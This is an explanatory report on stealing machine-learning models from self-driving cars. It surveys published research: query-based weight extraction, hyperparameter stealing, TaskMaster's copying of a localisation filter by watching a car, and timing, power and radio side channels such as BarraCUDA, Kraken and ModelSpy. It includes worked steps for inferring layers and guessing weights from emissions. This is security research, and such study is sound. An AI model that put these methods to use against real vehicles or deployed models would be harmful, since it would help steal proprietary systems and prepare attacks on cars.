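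Liu's team still assumes that the attacker can submit any real numbers as input, that all neurons are ReLUs and that the network calculates with 64-bit precision. The basic method does not work on smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, because they have no bends, although Chen's team cites newer attacks on some other types. Precision may be the bigger problem for someone attacking a car's model. If the network calculates with 8-bit integers, like the one Keen Lab studied, its output changes in small steps, which the attacker would have to distinguish from the bends.

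### Working out a training setting from the weights

An attacker who has the weights, whether from the chip or from one of these attacks, can sometimes calculate some of the settings the developer used to train the model. *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning* (Wang and Gong, 2018) targets λ, the strength of the penalty on large weights. Developers often choose λ by training the model many times with different values, which is expensive.

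The attack solves for λ in the equation ∇L(w) + λ∇R(w) = 0, which holds at the end of training. An attacker who has the weights, the training data and the training formula can calculate the gradients of the error (∇L) and of the penalty (∇R), so λ is the only unknown.

A model y = wx has one weight and is trained on two examples, (x, y) = (1, 2) and (2, 3). Training minimizes L + λR, where the error L is the sum of the squared differences between the predictions and the true values, and the penalty R is w². If training gives w = 1, the model predicts 1 and 2, each too low by 1, so ∇L = −2(1×1 + 2×1) = −6 and ∇R = 2w = 2. The gradient of L + λR is zero at the minimum, so −6 + 2λ = 0 and λ = 3.

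A model with many weights provides one such equation for each. Training stops near the minimum and not exactly at it, so the equations disagree slightly, and the attacker takes the value that fits them best:

λ = −(∇R · ∇L) / (∇R · ∇R).

For several kinds of regression, the estimates were within 0.01% of the true λ. They were most accurate for methods that have an exact solution and somewhat less accurate for methods that approach the minimum step by step. The attack also worked on small neural networks with one hidden layer.

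Wang and Gong proved that the error in the estimate of λ is proportional to the distance between the weights and the nearest minimum when that distance is small. In their experiment, the error grew faster at larger distances. Developers of large networks often stop training well before a minimum, so the estimate would probably be worse for a driving model.

The attack can also be used after equation solving has recovered a model's weights. On Amazon's machine-learning service, which disclosed neither weights nor λ, the two researchers trained a model on 3% of their data. They recovered its weights with 200 queries, calculated λ and used it to train on all the data. This cost $0.16, compared with $1.02 for Amazon's full procedure, and the two resulting models' accuracies were within 1% of each other.

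Rounding a model's weights hides λ, the strength of the penalty on large weights, better for some models than for others. For LASSO, a regression method that penalises the absolute size of the weights, the estimate of λ was still within about 0.1% when the weights were rounded to one decimal place. Rounding protected λ better when the penalty was on the squared weights, as is common in neural networks. An 8-bit copy of a driving model might therefore reveal less about λ than the developer's original.

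The attack needs the training data and the exact training formula, so a carmaker's main protection is that the data never leaves the company. An insider who could take both could probably take the training settings as well. An outsider would have a better chance against a company that fine-tunes an open model on public footage.

The method covers only penalty strengths. Wang and Gong leave the learning rate, the number of examples per step and the architecture to future work. They add that some settings may be impossible to recover, because two training methods with different values of λ could produce identical weights.

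### Steering models, classifiers and cars

Each output of a steering model reveals more information than a class label. A label for one of 43 traffic signs carries at most 5.4 bits, while a steering command with four reliable digits carries about 13. Tramèr's label-only attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries as equation-solving attacks. Chen's label-only attack on LeNet-5's convolutional layers took about 13 times as many queries as an earlier attack that used precise outputs.

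However, a classifier that returns all its probabilities can reveal more than a steering model, which returns one number per query. The face-recognition model returned 40. Driving models that output a whole planned path, or object detectors that return positions and confidence scores, would also return many numbers per query.

The greater difficulty is querying the model in a car. Juuti's team lists self-driving cars as possible targets, but assumes that attackers can query the model even when hardware protects its weights. A production car has no such interface for outsiders. An attacker who breaks in can create one, but it may be slow. At Keen Lab's pace of at least one second per attempt, the 3 million queries of Carlini's attack would take at least 34 days, and the 2.1 billion of the label-only attack on LeNet-5 would take at least 66 years. An attacker who could run the network at full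 speed, or move the chip to a laboratory bench, would need much less time.

An attacker who shows images to the camera instead of injecting them into the model can't use the most exact extraction methods. Tramèr's team distinguishes direct queries, which go straight into the model, from indirect ones, which pass through preprocessing that the attacker may not know. Camera noise, cropping and compression would erase the tiny input changes that cryptanalytic extraction relies on. Many recent driving models also use several frames at a time, so the output for one image depends on the images before it.

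Surrogate training is least affected by these conditions, since it can learn from noisy input-output pairs and from images the attacker did not choose. A car's owner could train a copy on camera images and steering commands recorded during ordinary driving. But most of that driving would be on clear, fairly straight roads, where almost any competent model steers the same way. The copy would be least reliable in rare situations and on altered images, where someone preparing an attack most needs it to match the original.

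## Has anyone extracted part of a driving system by observing it?

Yes, but the clearest published case recovered a few settings rather than a neural network. *Play the Imitation Game* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes TaskMaster, an attack on the part of a self-driving system that works out where the car is. The attacker records the sensor readings that go in and the positions or driving commands that come out, then searches for the settings that best explain them. The attacker doesn't need to submit chosen inputs, which someone who buys a car cannot easily do. The team tested the attack on recorded data, not on an actual car.

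### A filter with secret settings

The target is an error-state Kalman filter, a set of equations that combines satellite, lidar and inertial readings into one estimate of the car's position, speed and heading. Baidu's Apollo driving system uses one. The filter alternates between two steps.

In the prediction step, the filter uses the inertial unit's measurements of acceleration and rotation to move its last estimate forward:

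x⁻ = Fx + Bu

P⁻ = FPFᵀ + Q

Here x is the last estimate, u is the inertial reading, and F and B are standard equations of motion. P is the uncertainty in x, and Q adds to it at every step because inertial readings are imperfect.

In the update step, a satellite or lidar reading z arrives and the filter corrects its prediction:

K = P⁻Hᵀ(HP⁻Hᵀ + R)⁻¹

x = x⁻ + K(z − Hx⁻)

H selects the parts of the estimate that the sensor measures, and R describes how noisy the sensor is. K, the gain, sets how far the estimate moves towards the reading. The filter then reduces P, since the reading has added information.

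Suppose a filter tracking a car along a line predicts a position of 10.0 metres, with P⁻ = 0.04, and the satellite receiver measures 10.4 metres. If R = 0.12, then K = 0.04/(0.04 + 0.12) = 0.25, and the new estimate is 10.1 metres. If R = 0.01, then K = 0.8, and the estimate is 10.32 metres. The developers' choice of R therefore determines which sensor the car relies on more.

An attacker who sees 10.0, 10.4 and 10.1 can calculate that K = 0.25, and therefore that R is three times P⁻. They cannot tell whether R and P⁻ are 0.12 and 0.04 or 1.2 and 0.4, because both pairs produce the same estimate. If the receiver had reported 10.0 metres, the estimate would have stayed at 10.0 whatever R was, and the attacker would have learned nothing about R.

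The equations are in textbooks, but good values of Q and R are hard to find. One of the Apollo filter's developers told Zhang and colleagues that specialists had needed more than six months to tune it. The filter's average error is 0.054 metres, compared with 1.17 and 1.91 metres for two academic filters. Baidu publishes most of Apollo's source code but releases the filter only as a compiled program. Zhang and colleagues spent five weeks trying to extract the settings from that program and failed. The program relies heavily on instructions that process several numbers at once, which their tools could not translate into readable code.

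### Three ways to watch the car

The team considered three attackers, all of whom want to reuse a competitor's tuning in their own cars.

| Attacker | Position | Inputs they see | Outputs they see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiretapper | Has the car to themselves and taps the links between its control units | Sensor readings | The filter's own estimates |
| Passenger | Rides in the car, and reads its sensor messages or brings their own sensors | Sensor readings | Steering, throttle and brake commands |
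| Follower | Drives close behind in a car with high-resolution sensors | Guesses at the sensor readings | Guesses at the commands |

The team preferred observing the system to breaking into it because they thought exploitable flaws in cars were very rare and quickly fixed. The Berlin students' attack on Tesla's computer a year later suggests that breaking in is easier than the team thought, at least for someone who owns the hardware.

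### How the copy learns the settings

The attacker writes a filter with the same equations as the target and starts with guesses for Q and R. They feed it the recorded sensor readings in order and compare its estimates with the target's, using the error

L = log( (1/N) Σ ‖xᵢ − x′ᵢ‖² ),

where N is the number of recorded points, xᵢ is the copy's estimate at point i and x′ᵢ is the target's. Every step of the filter is differentiable, so software can calculate how a small change in each setting would change L. It then adjusts the settings, much as it would adjust the weights of a neural network.

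Three measures make the search manageable:

- **Fewer unknowns.** Q is a 15 by 15 table with 225 entries, but the physics of the sensors leaves only four to find: the noise levels for velocity, orientation, accelerometer drift and gyroscope drift. The three R tables, for satellite position, lidar position and lidar heading, shrink from 27 entries to nine, because errors in different directions are independent. In a test with 45 unknowns in place of the four in Q, training needed twice as many passes through the data, and each pass took twice as long.
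- **Alternating optimisation.** The software adjusts Q while holding the R tables fixed, then does the reverse. Inertial readings arrive about 50 times as often as satellite readings, so the two groups need different step sizes.
- **A stand-in controller.** The passenger and the follower do not see the filter's estimates, only what the car does with them. The attacker therefore attaches a controller to the copy and compares commands instead of positions. Apollo's own steering controller solves an equation by repeated approximation, which prevents the software from calculating gradients. The team replaced it with the simpler controller that Stanford used to win a desert race for driverless cars in 2005.

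Before the controller uses the filter's estimates, Apollo also corrects them with code that Baidu has not released. The team replaced that code with a small neural network and trained it together with the copy.

The attacker has to know the filter's structure in advance. In *Play the Imitation Game*, a longer master's thesis on the same attack, Zhang (2022) also tried to copy the filter with recurrent networks instead of its equations. These networks feed their earlier results back in as they process a sequence. They performed poorly, partly because they had far more unknowns and too few satellite and lidar readings to learn from. A standard engineering toolbox that was given the structure estimated Q about as well as TaskMaster, but its values for R were wrong by 210% to 530%.

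### How close the copies came

The data came from a research vehicle that a person drove through Korean cities and along highways. The team replayed the recorded sensor readings through two target filters, one they had built from a published tutorial and one from Apollo 2.5. Of the 31 recordings, they used the five on which both filters worked reliably. They trained each copy on 1,000 points from one recording, about 25 seconds of driving, and tested it on the other four. Training took just under four hours on one graphics card.

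The table shows the average distance between the copy's estimates and the target's, with the range across the tests in brackets.

| Attacker | Copy of the team's own filter | Copy of Apollo's filter |
|---|---|---|
| Wiretapper | 0.06 m (0.03–0.09) | 0.77 m (0.37–1.18) |
| Passenger | 0.02 m (0.01–0.04) | 0.96 m (0.62–1.26) |
| Follower | 2.2 m (0.6–5.7) | 1.8 m (1.3–3.1) |

Twenty-five seconds was enough for the team's own filter. The error was 0.59 metres with only 100 points, and 5,000 points gave no improvement over 1,000. The settings in the wiretapper's copy were also off by only 1.3% on average.

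That accuracy may depend on a good starting point. According to the main text, the search began from random values, but the appendix says that the starting values came from earlier published work and cites the tutorial the team had used to build the target. When the team started R at 10 to 100 times its true size, the error in the wiretapper's settings rose to 92%. We would expect this from the toy example, since the outputs reveal the ratios between the noise values much better than their overall size. The wrong overall size would not matter to a thief, because a filter with the right ratios gives the same positions.

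The passenger did better than the wiretapper on the team's own filter despite seeing less. The team suggests this is because controllers smooth out noise. The test may also have been too easy, because the team describes adding noise only for the follower and does not say which controller produced the target's commands. If the target and the copy shared a controller, the passenger had an advantage that a real one would lack. Zhang found that putting one setting of the stand-in controller in the wrong range raised the error in the recovered filter settings from about 1% to more than 700%. So the attacker needs a controller that behaves much like the target's, though not the exact one.

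Apollo's filter was harder to copy, probably because it contains steps that the team could not reproduce. The passenger's copy still differed from Apollo's by an average of only 0.98 metres, compared with 8.63 metres for the team's own filter before any extraction. The team concludes that a competitor who started from the copy would find tuning easier, which is plausible, but nobody has measured how much of the six months it would save.

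The copy would also be a poor guide for a car. On one of the city recordings, Apollo's estimates were within 0.074 metres of the true position on average, while a wiretapper's copy gave estimates 0.95 metres from Apollo's, so the copy must have been nearly 0.9 metres from the true position. A car 1.8 metres wide, centred in a 3.5-metre lane, has only 0.85 metres to spare on each side. The team did not drive a real car with any of the extracted filters.

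The follower learned very little about the settings. Its estimates were wrong by about 400% to 590% for the team's own filter. The team notes that the copy's error in metres is comparable to that of academic filters, but a competitor can download an academic filter without following anyone. The team simulated the follower's observations by adding random errors to the recorded data, averaging 0.05 to 0.1 for the sensor readings and 0.5 to 1 for the commands. It did not test whether someone in another car could measure the readings and commands that well.

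A stolen filter could also help someone send a car off course. In an existing attack, someone transmits false satellite signals that gradually pull the fused position away from the true one. To find settings that work, the attacker has to follow the target car, or another of the same model, for about half a day. Zhang searched for settings on the copy instead. The settings found this way succeeded every time against the team's own filter but only 7% of the time against Apollo's. The thesis gives no success rate for settings chosen without a copy, so it is unclear whether the copy helped against Apollo.

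### What the team suggests as a defence

Companies that offer models online can look for suspicious patterns in customers' queries, but this would not detect TaskMaster, which sends no queries. A carmaker also cannot stop another driver from watching its cars. Zhang and colleagues suggest defending against the wiretapper and the passenger by encrypting the car's internal messages and building control units that erase the filter's settings when someone tampers with the units. A false alarm could leave a car unable to locate itself, so the erasure mechanism would have to be very reliable.

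These measures would not affect the follower, who learned the least. A passenger who could no longer read the commands would have to infer them from the car's movements, much as the follower did.

### Cruise control

Traffic researchers have been estimating the settings of production cars from their behaviour for years, without presenting it as an attack. Their usual subject is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. A common model of it is

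a = k₁(s − τv) + k₂(v_lead − v),

where a is the car's acceleration, s the gap to the car ahead, v the car's own speed and v_lead the speed of the car ahead. The unknowns are τ, the time gap that the system tries to keep, and k₁ and k₂, which set how strongly it reacts to errors in the gap and in speed.

If both cars travel steadily at 30 metres per second with a gap of 45 metres, then a = 0 and v_lead = v, so τ = 45/30 = 1.5 seconds. The observer can't learn k₁ or k₂ from steady driving, however long they watch, and can only estimate them when the car ahead changes speed.

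An observer can control some of a driving system's inputs by driving the car ahead of it. *On-Road Testing to Characterize Speed-Following Behavior in Production Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes tests in which a lead car changed speed in planned ways so that the researchers could tune parts of the speed-following equations separately. This is the closest on-road equivalent to sending a model chosen queries. The researchers also recorded messages from the test vehicle's internal network, which gave them some of the access a wiretapper would have.

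The method works on many brands. In *Are Commercially Implemented Adaptive Cruise Control Systems String Stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues estimated the parameters of a similar equation for seven 2018 car models from more than 1,200 miles of driving. They wanted to know whether small changes in speed grow as they pass down a line of such cars. *Physics-augmented models to simulate commercial adaptive cruise control (ACC) systems* (2021) compares 90 variants of such equations using recordings of an Audi, a Tesla, a Mercedes and a BMW. Including a delay for the car's perception noticeably improved the fit.

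These equations imitate the cars' behaviour well enough for a traffic simulation, but they may not match the software inside the cars. The extraction is modest because the equations describe how a car follows another on an open road, not how it recognises pedestrians.

### Perception models and driving policies

Few extractions of perception and planning networks have been published, and as of late 2026 nobody appears to have reported recovering one from a production car by observation. Lekkala and colleagues made their two copies by sending images directly to the models. They argue that an attacker could collect unlimited data from a real car for free, which is true of camera images but not of the model's outputs. Gupta and Passerone's 2026 survey lists queries, distillation, reverse engineering, unauthorised access and side channels as routes to extracting a vehicle's vision model, but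 not watching the car drive.

Most research on copying decision-making models concerns software agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model, called a policy, learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (2020) adapts the distinction between accuracy and fidelity for policies. A copy is accurate if it earns nearly the same total reward as the original, and faithful if it chooses its actions with nearly the same probabilities.

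*Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* (2019) examines whether an attacker can copy a policy from a limited number of passive observations and use the copy to prepare adversarial examples against the original. Like TaskMaster, *Model Extraction Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning Based Controllers* (2023) makes up for scarce observations with prior knowledge. The attacker knows the controller's training objective, trains a set of candidates for it, and uses a few observed pairs of situations and actions to find the candidates closest to the target. The attack needed little data in numerical experiments, but a carmaker's training objective is normally private, and someone observing a real car does not see exactly what its model receives as input.

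The closest attempts to extract a driving model use logs that the companies have released. In *Waymo Driverless Car Data Analysis and Driving Modeling using CNN and LSTM*, a student project at Columbia University, Misraa, Jain and Dhakad (2025) tried to infer Waymo's undisclosed algorithm from 1,000 public 20-second recordings. Their best network predicted the car's acceleration from the front camera, the speeds of the car and the vehicle ahead, and the distance between them. Its average error on new recordings was 0.16.

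That figure may be larger than it looks. The students calculated acceleration as the change in velocity between frames, and the recordings have ten frames per second. If the velocities are in metres per second, an error of 0.16 per frame is 1.6 m/s², about as much as gentle braking. The students did not let the network drive, even in a simulator, so they did not test how its errors would accumulate. The project produced a rough predictor of acceleration but did not show how Waymo's planner works.

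Public logs also differ from how the cars drive now. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (Zhang, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compared one of Waymo's datasets with helicopter footage of driverless robotaxis around Phoenix and Chandler, Arizona, in January 2023. The robotaxis kept shorter gaps and braked more abruptly than the dataset suggested. The dataset's 103,354 driving scenarios have not changed since 2021. Waymo's software had smoothed the recorded movements, using later frames to correct earlier ones, which tends to hide sudden braking and delayed starts. The researchers caution that some of the difference may come from newer software or from the particular streets they filmed.

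The helicopter footage provides a rare measurement of how accurately an outsider can track cars. The error in the distance a car had travelled was typically about 1.1 metres along the road and 0.5 metres across it, while average speeds were accurate to about 0.06 metres per second. That is precise enough to study how a robotaxi follows traffic, but the position errors are much larger than the errors of 0.05 to 0.1 in the sensor readings of TaskMaster's simulated follower. A following car with lidar could probably measure positions better than a camera 500 feet up. A camera outside the car also cannot record what the car's own sensors received, so anyone training a copy has to guess the inputs as well as the reasons for each manoeuvre.

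## How do timing, power use and radio emissions reveal a model?

A chip running a neural network takes time, draws power and gives off radio waves, and all three vary from layer to layer. An attacker who records these side channels and has a similar chip to practise on can often work out the network's architecture without breaking into its software. The weights are much harder to recover. Researchers have extracted several thousand from a network that has millions, but they lacked the resources to extract the rest.

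### What a layer's work gives away

A convolutional layer does the same amount of arithmetic for every image, whatever the image shows, unless the chip saves time by skipping zeros. The layer's dimensions determine that amount. Suppose the layer receives C_in channels, which are stacked grids of numbers like the red, green and blue parts of a photograph. It has C_out filters, each k by k numbers wide and C_in deep, and each filter produces one output grid of H by W numbers. Then

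weights read = k² × C_in × C_out

numbers written = H × W × C_out

multiplications = H × W × k² × C_in × C_out.

The layer's duration grows with the number of multiplications. The weights and the outputs show up as traffic between the chip and its memory.

Take a layer whose duration corresponds to 231,211,008 multiplications. The attacker knows that C_in is 256, because the layer before it produced 256 channels. (This reasoning starts at the camera image, which has three.) Many designs fit, including these four:

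| Output grid | Filter size | Number of filters | Weights read | Numbers written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14×14 | 3×3 | 512 | 1,179,648 | 100,352 |
| 14×14 | 1×1 | 4,608 | 1,179,648 | 903,168 |
| 28×28 | 3×3 | 128 | 294,912 | 100,352 |
| 28×28 | 1×1 | 1,152 | 294,912 | 903,168 |

Memory traffic narrows the choice to one. If the chip reads 1,179,648 weights, it uses each one 231,211,008 / 1,179,648 = 196 times, so the output grid is 14×14. If it writes 100,352 numbers, there are 100,352 / 196 = 512 filters. Then k² = 1,179,648 / (256 × 512) = 9, so the filters are 3×3. The number of input values the chip reads gives the stride, which is 1 if it reads 50,176 (a 14×14 input) and 2 if it reads 200,704 (a 28×28 input).

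Real measurements are less exact. With an error of 1%, a layer of 184 filters of size 5×5 would also fit the number of weights. An attacker can rule that out only by assuming that the developers used conventional round numbers of filters, such as 64 or 512. Unusual designs are therefore harder to recover.

### Caches and memory traffic

Many early attacks used only a spy program running on the same computer as the network, without measuring equipment. Programs on one chip usually share a cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. When the network's data pushes the spy program's data out of the cache, the spy program can detect this because its next reads take longer. *Demystifying Arch-hints for Model Extraction* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) lists eight earlier attacks that used cache activity, memory traffic or the duration of each step. Five of them relied on the cache, and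 six applied only to cloud servers, where strangers routinely share hardware. Strangers don't normally share a car's driving computer, and an attacker who can install a program there may have easier ways to get the model.

Encrypting the memory does not remove this leak. *AI Attacks AI* (Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay, 2025) describes a 2018 attack by Hua and colleagues in which the pattern of memory accesses revealed a network's structure even though the data in memory was encrypted. Encryption hides the values of the weights but not how many of them the chip reads, or when. Hua and colleagues added their own circuit to the chip to record the accesses, which an attacker could not easily do to a finished car.

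Wang, Zeng and colleagues looked at unified memory, a system that lets a processor and a graphics chip (GPU) use the same data without the programmer copying it across. If the GPU needs data that is still in the processor's memory, it raises a page fault, and the system then moves the missing data over. Their attack, UMProbe, uses the fact that different layers cause different combinations of faults and movements:

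| Layer | Page faults | Data moved to the GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional or fully connected | Yes | Yes, the weights |
| Pooling, or a shortcut that adds an earlier layer's output | Yes | No |
| Normalisation or ReLU | No | No |

A convolutional layer causes faults when it first writes to its output area and again when it first reads its weights. A pooling layer has no weights, so it causes faults only for its output area. Normalisation and ReLU layers work on data that is already on the GPU and cause no such faults, so UMProbe distinguishes them by their cache activity.

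The amount of data moved was almost equal to the size of the layer's weights. For one layer the paper reports 4,608 bytes, which must mean kilobytes, because a layer with 512 filters of 3×3 and 256 input channels, like the one in the worked example, has exactly 4,608 kilobytes of weights at four bytes each.

A trained classifier then guesses the type of each step, and a second program assembles the guesses into the most likely sequence of layers. UMProbe recovered the sequence with 95% accuracy for almost all the test networks. The test used a desktop GPU, and the attacker had to tap the link between it and the processor. Many in-car chips combine the GPU and processor on one piece of silicon and have no such link. The faults occur when the GPU first uses data, so the attacker would probably also have to catch the network's first run after loading.

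Attackers sharing a chip can also measure its power use from the inside. Lomet, Salvador and colleagues (2025), in *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters*, placed a sensor circuit next to an accelerator on a reprogrammable chip. In 337 milliseconds, they could tell with more than 95% accuracy how many calculations the accelerator did in parallel and whether it used 4-bit or 6-bit numbers. There were only eight possible combinations, and the team did not try to recover the network's layers, but an attacker who wants the weights needs to know hardware settings like these first.

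### Power use: the attack on NVDLA

NVDLA is an accelerator whose design NVIDIA has published. Gupta and colleagues recovered the architectures of networks running on it by measuring the chip's power use.

NVDLA breaks a convolution into short operations, each of which keeps a few weights fixed and feeds in a new part of the image every clock cycle. In an example from an earlier version of *AI Attacks AI*, a 3×3 filter on a 7×7 image takes 12 such operations to produce one row of output. A larger filter has more weights, so it needs more operations and takes longer. Padding also increases the time, while a larger stride reduces it.

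The number of filters affects both the height and the length of the signal. The version of NVDLA that the team tested processes up to eight filters at once, and each additional filter raises the power use. A layer with 20 filters therefore appears as two full batches of eight and a weaker batch of four. A fully connected layer with 500 outputs appeared as 62 long peaks followed by a short one for the last four outputs.

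The team trained about 42 small digit recognisers with different settings, recorded each one's power use, and used the recordings to train eight attack networks, each to identify one or two settings. They then tested the attack networks on the digit recogniser LeNet, using 100 recordings for each setting. The attack identified the filter size and the number of parallel filters every time, the padding 99% of the time and the stride 98% of the time. It was least accurate at identifying whether a pooling layer kept the maximum or the average, which it got right 95% of the time.

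These percentages come from an easy test. LeNet is tiny, the recordings covered only its first convolutional and pooling layers, and the attack chose among just three filter sizes. The team's oscilloscope could not store a whole run at full detail, so they recorded it in pieces over many repeats of the same run. They argue that the method would work directly on much larger networks because these have the same kinds of layer, but they did not test this.

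Gupta and colleagues report that NVIDIA's Jetson Xavier computers, which are made for robots and other devices, contain the NVDLA accelerator. NVIDIA has also sold Xavier chips for cars, so some vehicles probably contain a related accelerator. But the experiment is weak evidence of how well the attack would work on a car's chip, because the team tested the smallest of NVDLA's three versions on a reprogrammable test board. It ran at 50 MHz and needed about half a second for a four-layer network. A production chip runs faster and does far more in parallel, which makes the signal less distinct.

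### Radio emission close to the chip

A probe near the chip can pick up its radio emissions without changes to the wiring. Maia and colleagues had to place their sensor within millimetres of a GPU's power cable. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) combines radio emissions with timing to tell architectures apart on a small embedded GPU.

TPUXtract, a 2025 attack by Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, recovers the architecture, but not the weights, of networks on Google's Edge TPU, an accelerator for small devices. Gupta and colleagues credit it as the first attack of its kind to handle networks whose layers do not form a simple chain. It builds templates, which are reference signals for possible layers, during the attack instead of training a classifier in advance. The process takes about three hours per layer, so a network with 100 layers would take about 12 days.

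#### How a probe can read a weight

To get the weights, an attacker guesses a value, predicts how the signal should change from one input to the next if the guess is right, and checks the prediction against measurements. Suppose the secret weight is 3 and the chip multiplies it by the inputs 1, 3, 5 and 7. The products are 3, 9, 15 and 21, which in binary contain 2, 2, 4 and 3 ones. Handling a number with more ones tends to produce a stronger signal, so if the probe measures strengths of 2.1, 1.9, 4.2 and 3.0, they fit the pattern predicted for a weight of 3, which supports that guess.

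| Guess | Predicted ones | Correlation with the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2, 2, 4, 3 | 0.996 |
| 5 | 2, 4, 3, 3 | −0.08 |

The correct guess stands out. A guess of 6 would do as well as 3, however, because doubling a binary number only adds a zero at the end. In a real network the chip adds each product to a running total, and the two guesses then predict different totals:

s_j = s_(j−1) + w_j × x_j.

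Here s_j is the total after j steps, w_j the weight and x_j the input. An attacker who has found the earlier weights knows s_(j−1) and can test guesses for w_j one at a time.

Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) used this method on two of NVIDIA's small Jetson computers in *BarraCUDA*, published at USENIX Security in 2025. They removed the cooling block and placed a probe beside the capacitors that supply the chip with power. They used a second, identical computer, on which they could set the weights, to learn where and when each weight leaked.

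| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Weight format | 16-bit | 8-bit |
| Recovered from the EfficientNet-B0 image classifier | 9,564 parameters in two layers | 316 parameters in one layer |
| Recordings needed, at most | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to make the recordings | 10 days | 1 day |
| Computing time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

The signal is so faint that the attack needs millions of recordings, but the attacker can reuse them for every weight. Computing time is the bottleneck. The next table shows the estimated time for other networks at six minutes per weight.

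| Network | Parameters | One machine | 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two layers in BarraCUDA | 9,564 | 40 days | 1 hour |
| NVIDIA's DAVE-2 | 250,000 | 2.9 years | 1 day |
| KE:SAI's open driving model | 68 million | 776 years | 9 months |
| Tesla's version 15 | 10 billion | 114,000 years | 114 years |

BarraCUDA describes full extraction of EfficientNet-B0 as beyond its authors' resources but within reach of a well-funded company or state. For a model like Tesla's, the attack would have to become thousands of times cheaper.

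Attackers face two further problems in deeper layers. First, to guess a weight, they must calculate the numbers entering its layer from the weights already recovered, so an early mistake causes errors in everything after it. Simulations in *Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024) showed that such errors make current methods inefficient. Second, with 8-bit weights, the format Keen Lab found in Tesla's software, the chip combines four weights in one step. Attackers must therefore guess all four together, which means about 4.3 billion combinations instead of 256. They can avoid this by choosing inputs that are zero for three of the four weights. That is simple in the first layer, but the BarraCUDA team could not say whether it would work deeper in the network.

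#### Faster extraction with Kraken

BarraCUDA attacked the GPU's general-purpose cores, but newer networks mostly run on Tensor Cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) was the first to extract weights from Tensor Cores.

Parallel computation normally hides the signal from any one weight in noise, but Kraken improved the attack by using the parallelism. When a Tensor Core multiplies the same weight by 16 different inputs at once, the attacker predicts the combined signal of all 16 results instead of treating 15 of them as noise. The attacker can also combine signals from different moments, because the chip reuses each weight as the filter slides across the image.

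The team recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network on a Jetson Orin Nano. They report an average of 100,000 recordings per weight, although they give 300,000 elsewhere, and compare this with the millions that BarraCUDA needed. This comparison overstates the improvement, because BarraCUDA's millions were mostly for 16-bit weights on the older computer, and it averaged 300,000 for 8-bit weights on an Orin Nano. Combining three moments helped more clearly, since one weight then stood out after 10,000 recordings. The attack still relied on chosen inputs, with three of every four set to zero.

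The Kraken team point out that an attacker does not always need all the weights. Many developers adapt a public model with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. An attacker who knows the public model needs to extract only the additional weights. This could apply to a carmaker that fine-tunes an open driving model.

### Radio emission from several metres away

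ModelSpy, the system with which Xiao and colleagues rebuilt architectures for their adversarial attacks, works without touching the computer. It relies on the same principle as AM radio. Parts of a GPU, such as its memory clock and voltage regulators, constantly emit radio waves at a steady rhythm. When the network reads or writes memory, the strength of those waves changes:

received signal(t) = steady wave(t) × memory activity(t).

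Memory activity follows the layers, as in the worked example, so the signal's strength rises and falls in steps that match them. Xiao and colleagues received the signal with an antenna and a software-controlled radio that fit in a backpack. They tuned the radio to 5 GHz, just below the Wi-Fi band, filtered out noise and kept 10,000 values per second.

A neural network then infers the architecture from the signal. It uses the whole recording as context and labels each moment with a layer type. It also estimates settings such as filter size separately at every moment within a layer, and the final value for each setting is the most common estimate.

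Training such a network takes many labelled examples, and radio recordings are slow to label. The team therefore trained it mostly on logs of memory activity, which NVIDIA's software can record and label automatically. They used 2,300 architectures for this and only 260 for fine-tuning on real radio signals. They then tested the system on 260 architectures not used in either stage.

At a distance of one metre, averaged over five consumer GPUs, ModelSpy labelled 97.6% of moments with the right layer type and got 94.0% of the layer settings right. The first figure counts moments, so it gives less weight to short layers, which were the hardest to recognise. A stricter measure is the number of layers an attacker would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the recovered sequence, as a share of the true sequence's length. This error rate averaged 14%, ranging from about 5% for variants of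 AlexNet to 20% for variants of ResNet-101, which has many more layers and shortcuts. The errors mattered little to someone who wanted a working copy of the design, because four reconstructed networks trained on the original data each came within about one percentage point of the original's accuracy.

ModelSpy's accuracy falls gradually with distance, then sharply. On one of the GPUs, it still identified 86.7% of moments and 81.7% of settings at five metres. The team gives its working range as six metres, and at seven metres it identified only 42.3% of moments. A concrete wall only slightly lowered accuracy on settings, from 88.4% to 85.7%. In a preliminary test, the attack worked from more than ten metres with a dish antenna.

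No one has recovered a useful number of weights at such distances. Kraken tried with a language model, Llama 3.2 1B, running on a desktop GPU, with the antenna one metre away behind glass. The test assumed that seven weights in a group of eight were already known and tried to find the last one, in three different parts of the network. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked first among 5,106 candidates in one part, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. Kraken describes the leak as real but not yet practical to exploit.

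### What the attacker must have

Horváth, Lauret and colleagues compared 27 studies of physical side channels. Six attacked GPUs, and of these only BarraCUDA recovered weights. The studies generally assume that the attacker can get close to the device and owns an identical one to practise on, and that the device has no countermeasures, which the next section covers. Xiao and colleagues tested what happens when some of the usual conditions fail.

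| Condition | Effect on ModelSpy's layer accuracy when it fails | How easily an attacker on a car could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of chip to practise on | Falls from about 97% to an average of 70.5% on a different generation of GPU | Fairly easily, by buying another car or a scrapped computer |
| Same software library | Falls from 94.8% to 66.9% if the attacker trained only on the other of two common libraries | Hard if the carmaker uses its own software |
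| Little interference | Falls by 8.7 points with a busy Wi-Fi router one metre away | Hard, because a car's computer runs several tasks at once |

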